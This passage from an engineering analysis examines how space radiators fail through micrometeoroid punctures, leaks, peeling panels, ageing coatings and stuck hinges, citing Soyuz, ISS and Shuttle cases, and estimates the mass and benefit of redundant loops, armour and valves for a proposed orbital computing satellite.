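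According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia to Launch Replacement Soyuz, Bring Soyuz MS-22 Back Uncrewed*, Soyuz MS-22 lost all its coolant through one hole. Its spare pump could not help because both pumps served the same coolant loop. SpaceX says AI1 has "redundant pumping loops", but these protect against such a leak only if the loops share no coolant.

### Debris and micrometeoroids

The hole in Soyuz MS-22's radiator was less than a millimetre wide. Spaceflight Now's *Russia to launch replacement for damaged Soyuz crew ship at space station* reports that Russian engineers fired particles at a similar plate and concluded that a meteoroid about one millimetre across had hit the radiator at 7 km per second. Sergei Krikalev of the Russian space agency judged a repair riskier than launching a replacement.

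Two other Russian radiators leaked within a year, and the evidence that particles hit them is weaker. Russia attributed the leak on Progress MS-21, a cargo ship, to an external impact. In SpacePolicyOnline's *Progress MS-21 Leak Due to External Impact*, a NASA manager said she took this to include possible damage during launch. Russia did not explain the Nauka leak, and Spaceflight Now's *Spacewalking cosmonauts find radiator coolant leak* calls it extremely unlikely that micrometeoroids caused all three leaks. A design flaw could affect every satellite in a fleet built the same way, whereas a meteoroid disables only the satellite it hits.

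On the American side of the International Space Station, particles have hit all the radiators, but as of July 2026 no strike had made an ammonia loop leak, according to Rodriguez and Morton. The coolant tubes are only 3.2 millimetres wide and sit inside aluminium channels that shield them. Most of the panel is honeycomb, which can be punctured without losing coolant. *NASA evaluating MMOD strike damage on ISS radiator panel* (Bergin, 2014) reported a 30-centimetre puncture in the skin of one radiator, with no sign of a leak. NASA lists what is probably the same strike as a hole through the panel, likely made by a particle four to five millimetres across.

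This record is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that AI1's risk is low. The main radiators have accumulated roughly 8,600 square-metre-years in orbit, as much as 16 AI1 radiators would in five years. Zero leaks over that exposure is still statistically compatible with a leak risk of about one in six per satellite over five years. AI1 would also fly at about 600 km, where there is more debris because there is less air to drag it down, and its tubes may have thinner armour.

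A little armour can greatly reduce the risk from debris. Hyde, Lear and Cline's *MMOD Risk to the International Space Station* shows that, in the station's orbit, debris of at least two millimetres is about a hundred times rarer than debris of at least one millimetre. The numbers fall more slowly between two and ten millimetres, so heavier shields bring less benefit per kilogram. The study leaves out the station's American radiators.

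In August 2007 a particle passed completely through one of the Space Shuttle Endeavour's radiator panels, according to *STS-118 Radiator Impact Damage*. On a later shuttle flight, a particle struck a radiator coolant tube that engineers had reinforced with an extra strip of metal. NASA believes that without the strip the radiator would have leaked and the mission would have ended early.

### Leaks, hinges and peeling panels

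The panel that peeled in 2008 shows how a tiny defect can damage a radiator without draining its coolant. Rodriguez and Morton conclude that gas probably seeped from a flawed tube into the sealed honeycomb. Nine grams of nitrogen would have been enough. In tests on a similar panel, the honeycomb bonds began to fail at 1.4 to 2.8 bar, after which the gas could push the skin away.

NASA found the damage while photographing the radiators for another reason. The temperature readings showed no loss of cooling because the damaged panel was one of 24 in a loop with plenty of spare capacity. An operator of uncrewed satellites might never learn of such a failure. Perforated honeycomb, which lets trapped gas escape, would prevent this kind of damage.

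Any radiator that unfolds has a weakness at its hinges, where coolant has to pass through flexible joints. The seals that leaked in Loop B were in a quick-disconnect coupling, which lets astronauts replace parts. A satellite that nobody will repair can use welded joints instead, with flexible metal hoses only at the hinges.

Hinges can also stick. During the spacewalk to isolate Nauka's leaking radiator, the cosmonauts could not fully open one of the four panels on a radar they installed, according to NASA's *Cosmonauts Finish Spacewalk Following Hardware Installs and Inspections*. The station's radiators have a better record. In 2012 controllers redeployed one that had been out of use for years, although astronauts first had to remove its cover and release its restraints.

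### Coatings, atomic oxygen and temperature cycling

Ultraviolet light and contamination from thrusters or the satellite's own materials can darken a radiator's coating, making it absorb more sunlight. How much cooling is lost depends on where the panel points. The following figures are for an ideal 110 m² panel at 45°C whose solar absorptance is assumed to rise from 0.1 to 0.3 with age. They exclude sunlight reflected from Earth.

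| Panel position | New coating | Aged coating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees from edge-on to the Sun | 102 kW | 99 kW |
| 31 degrees, the worst solstice without rolling | 95 kW | 80 kW |
| Facing the Sun | 88 kW | 58 kW |

A satellite that points its radiator accurately loses only about 3 percent of its cooling as the radiator's coating ages. One that keeps the same side towards Earth loses 16 percent at the worst solstice, and its computers have to slow down by the same percentage unless they can tolerate warmer coolant.

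Atomic oxygen is another hazard. Sunlight splits oxygen molecules in the thin upper atmosphere into single atoms, which react with plastics and carbon when a satellite runs into them at almost 8 km per second. They damage only the surfaces they hit directly. Rodriguez and Morton found that the station's white paint and aluminium skin protect the glue underneath. The light carbon-fibre panels that Forethought bases its mass estimate on would need a protective layer. Atomic oxygen is much scarcer at 600 km than at the station's altitude of 400 km.

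Repeated heating and cooling strains the bonds between materials that expand by different amounts. The station passes through Earth's shadow on most of its orbits, nearly 16 times a day, but the investigators found that its panels were strong enough for these cycles. Freezing and thawing may still have worsened the tube flaw. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit would go through far fewer cycles.

### What the loss of a loop costs

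Suppose AI1's radiator has two 55 m² halves, each with its own loop, and sheds 120 kW at 56°C. If one loop drains, the other half can shed only 60 kW at that temperature. It could shed more by running hotter, which the chips could tolerate because at low power they are closer to the coolant's temperature. The GPUs would begin to throttle at about 82 kW, compared with about 145 kW for the intact radiator.

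The effect on computing also depends on which chips each loop cools. If each loop serves half of the blades, losing one loop stops 36 of the 72 GPUs. If both loops run through every cold plate, all 72 can continue at half power and would do more than half their normal work.

The two loops could also share the same panels, with their tubes alternating. With tubes ten centimetres apart, losing every second tube doubles the distance heat has to travel through the fins. Based on the earlier figures for aluminium fins, the panel would still shed about 88 percent as much heat, or 105 kW instead of 60. The remaining pump would need to move almost the whole load, and a large particle might cut two neighbouring tubes at once. But a leak or a pump failure in one loop would reduce computing power much less.

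The station's radiators have two separate flow paths through every panel. Loop A ran with only half of its flow paths for 16 years, according to NASA's slides on the peeled panel. As the station's heat load grew, one loop could no longer carry all of it, so NASA filled an extra flow path in each loop. On Loop A, NASA chose the path behind the peeled panel, which still held pressure.

### What the remedies weigh

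Isolation valves limit the coolant and radiator area lost to a leak. The station's valve modules weigh about 23 kg each, so dividing AI1's radiator into four sections with one module each would add about 90 kg. Smaller valves that don't need to be replaceable could be lighter.

A complete second loop also needs its own pump and a tank to absorb the coolant's expansion. The station's main pump module, which includes such a tank, weighs 354 kg, and the smaller assembly for the station's power equipment weighs 107 kg. Both are in housings that astronauts can remove, so a satellite would need less mass. If the loops use alternate tubes, the second one adds little coolant.

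Armour can be light if it covers only the tubes. A 110 m² panel with tubes ten centimetres apart has about 1,100 metres of tubing. Aluminium strips one centimetre wide and one millimetre thick, on both sides of every tube, would weigh about 60 kg. The strips would conduct heat to the surface and radiate it, unlike an insulating blanket.

A 15 percent reserve of radiator area adds 16.5 m². This weighs 66 kg at 4 kg per square metre, but would weigh more than 230 kg if it were as heavy per square metre as the station's radiators. Spare coolant for normal seepage adds little weight, because the station's large ammonia loops typically lose 0.2 to 0.7 kg a year when in good condition.

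Valves, armour and light spare panels would add about 215 kg to AI1, or 10 percent of its estimated mass, not counting a second pump. At 30 to 50 satellites per Starship, that adds 6 to 11 tons to each launch. SpaceX could launch extra satellites instead, but each would need its own expensive computer. A failed radiator also leaves working GPUs unusable, so some protection probably pays for itself even if the operator can tolerate losing satellites.

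### What vacuum-chamber tests can show

A thermal vacuum chamber surrounds the hardware with a vacuum and very cold walls, while lamps or heaters simulate heat from the Sun and Earth. Engineers can measure how much heat a radiator sheds, how evenly the coolant spreads and whether joints leak after hot and cold cycles. They can also deliberately freeze a panel. *Thermal/Vacuum Testing of an International Space Station Active Thermal Control System Radiator* describes a station panel built for surroundings as cold as −103°C, where ammonia would freeze for part of every orbit.

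Such tests are a good check on the basic cooling of a satellite like AI1, because gravity hardly affects a coolant that stays liquid. Starcloud's success in a chamber is therefore meaningful evidence that its radiator can shed heat, but weaker evidence of how long the pump will last. Bruckner and Manco recommend testing pumps with the shaft vertical, which takes the rotor's weight off the side bearings and exposes the small forces that matter in orbit.

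Size also limits testing, because no existing chamber could hold the whole of AI1 unfolded, with its 70-metre span. Engineers can test the radiator separately and combine the results by calculation, but they may miss heat from the solar arrays or a problem with the way the whole structure unfolds. NASA accepted a similar gap when it tested a complete cooling loop on the ground without a rotating radiator, and first ran the system in its final form in orbit.

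Test chambers also can't reproduce years of debris, ultraviolet light and atomic oxygen together. SpaceX can learn from its first satellites, but it could launch many more with the same slow-developing defect before anyone notices. The station's peeled panel was discovered 21 months after Loop A started up. If the first Kyber Galaxy flies at the end of 2027, a similar defect might not be discovered until the second half of 2029, well after Musk expects to be launching at scale.
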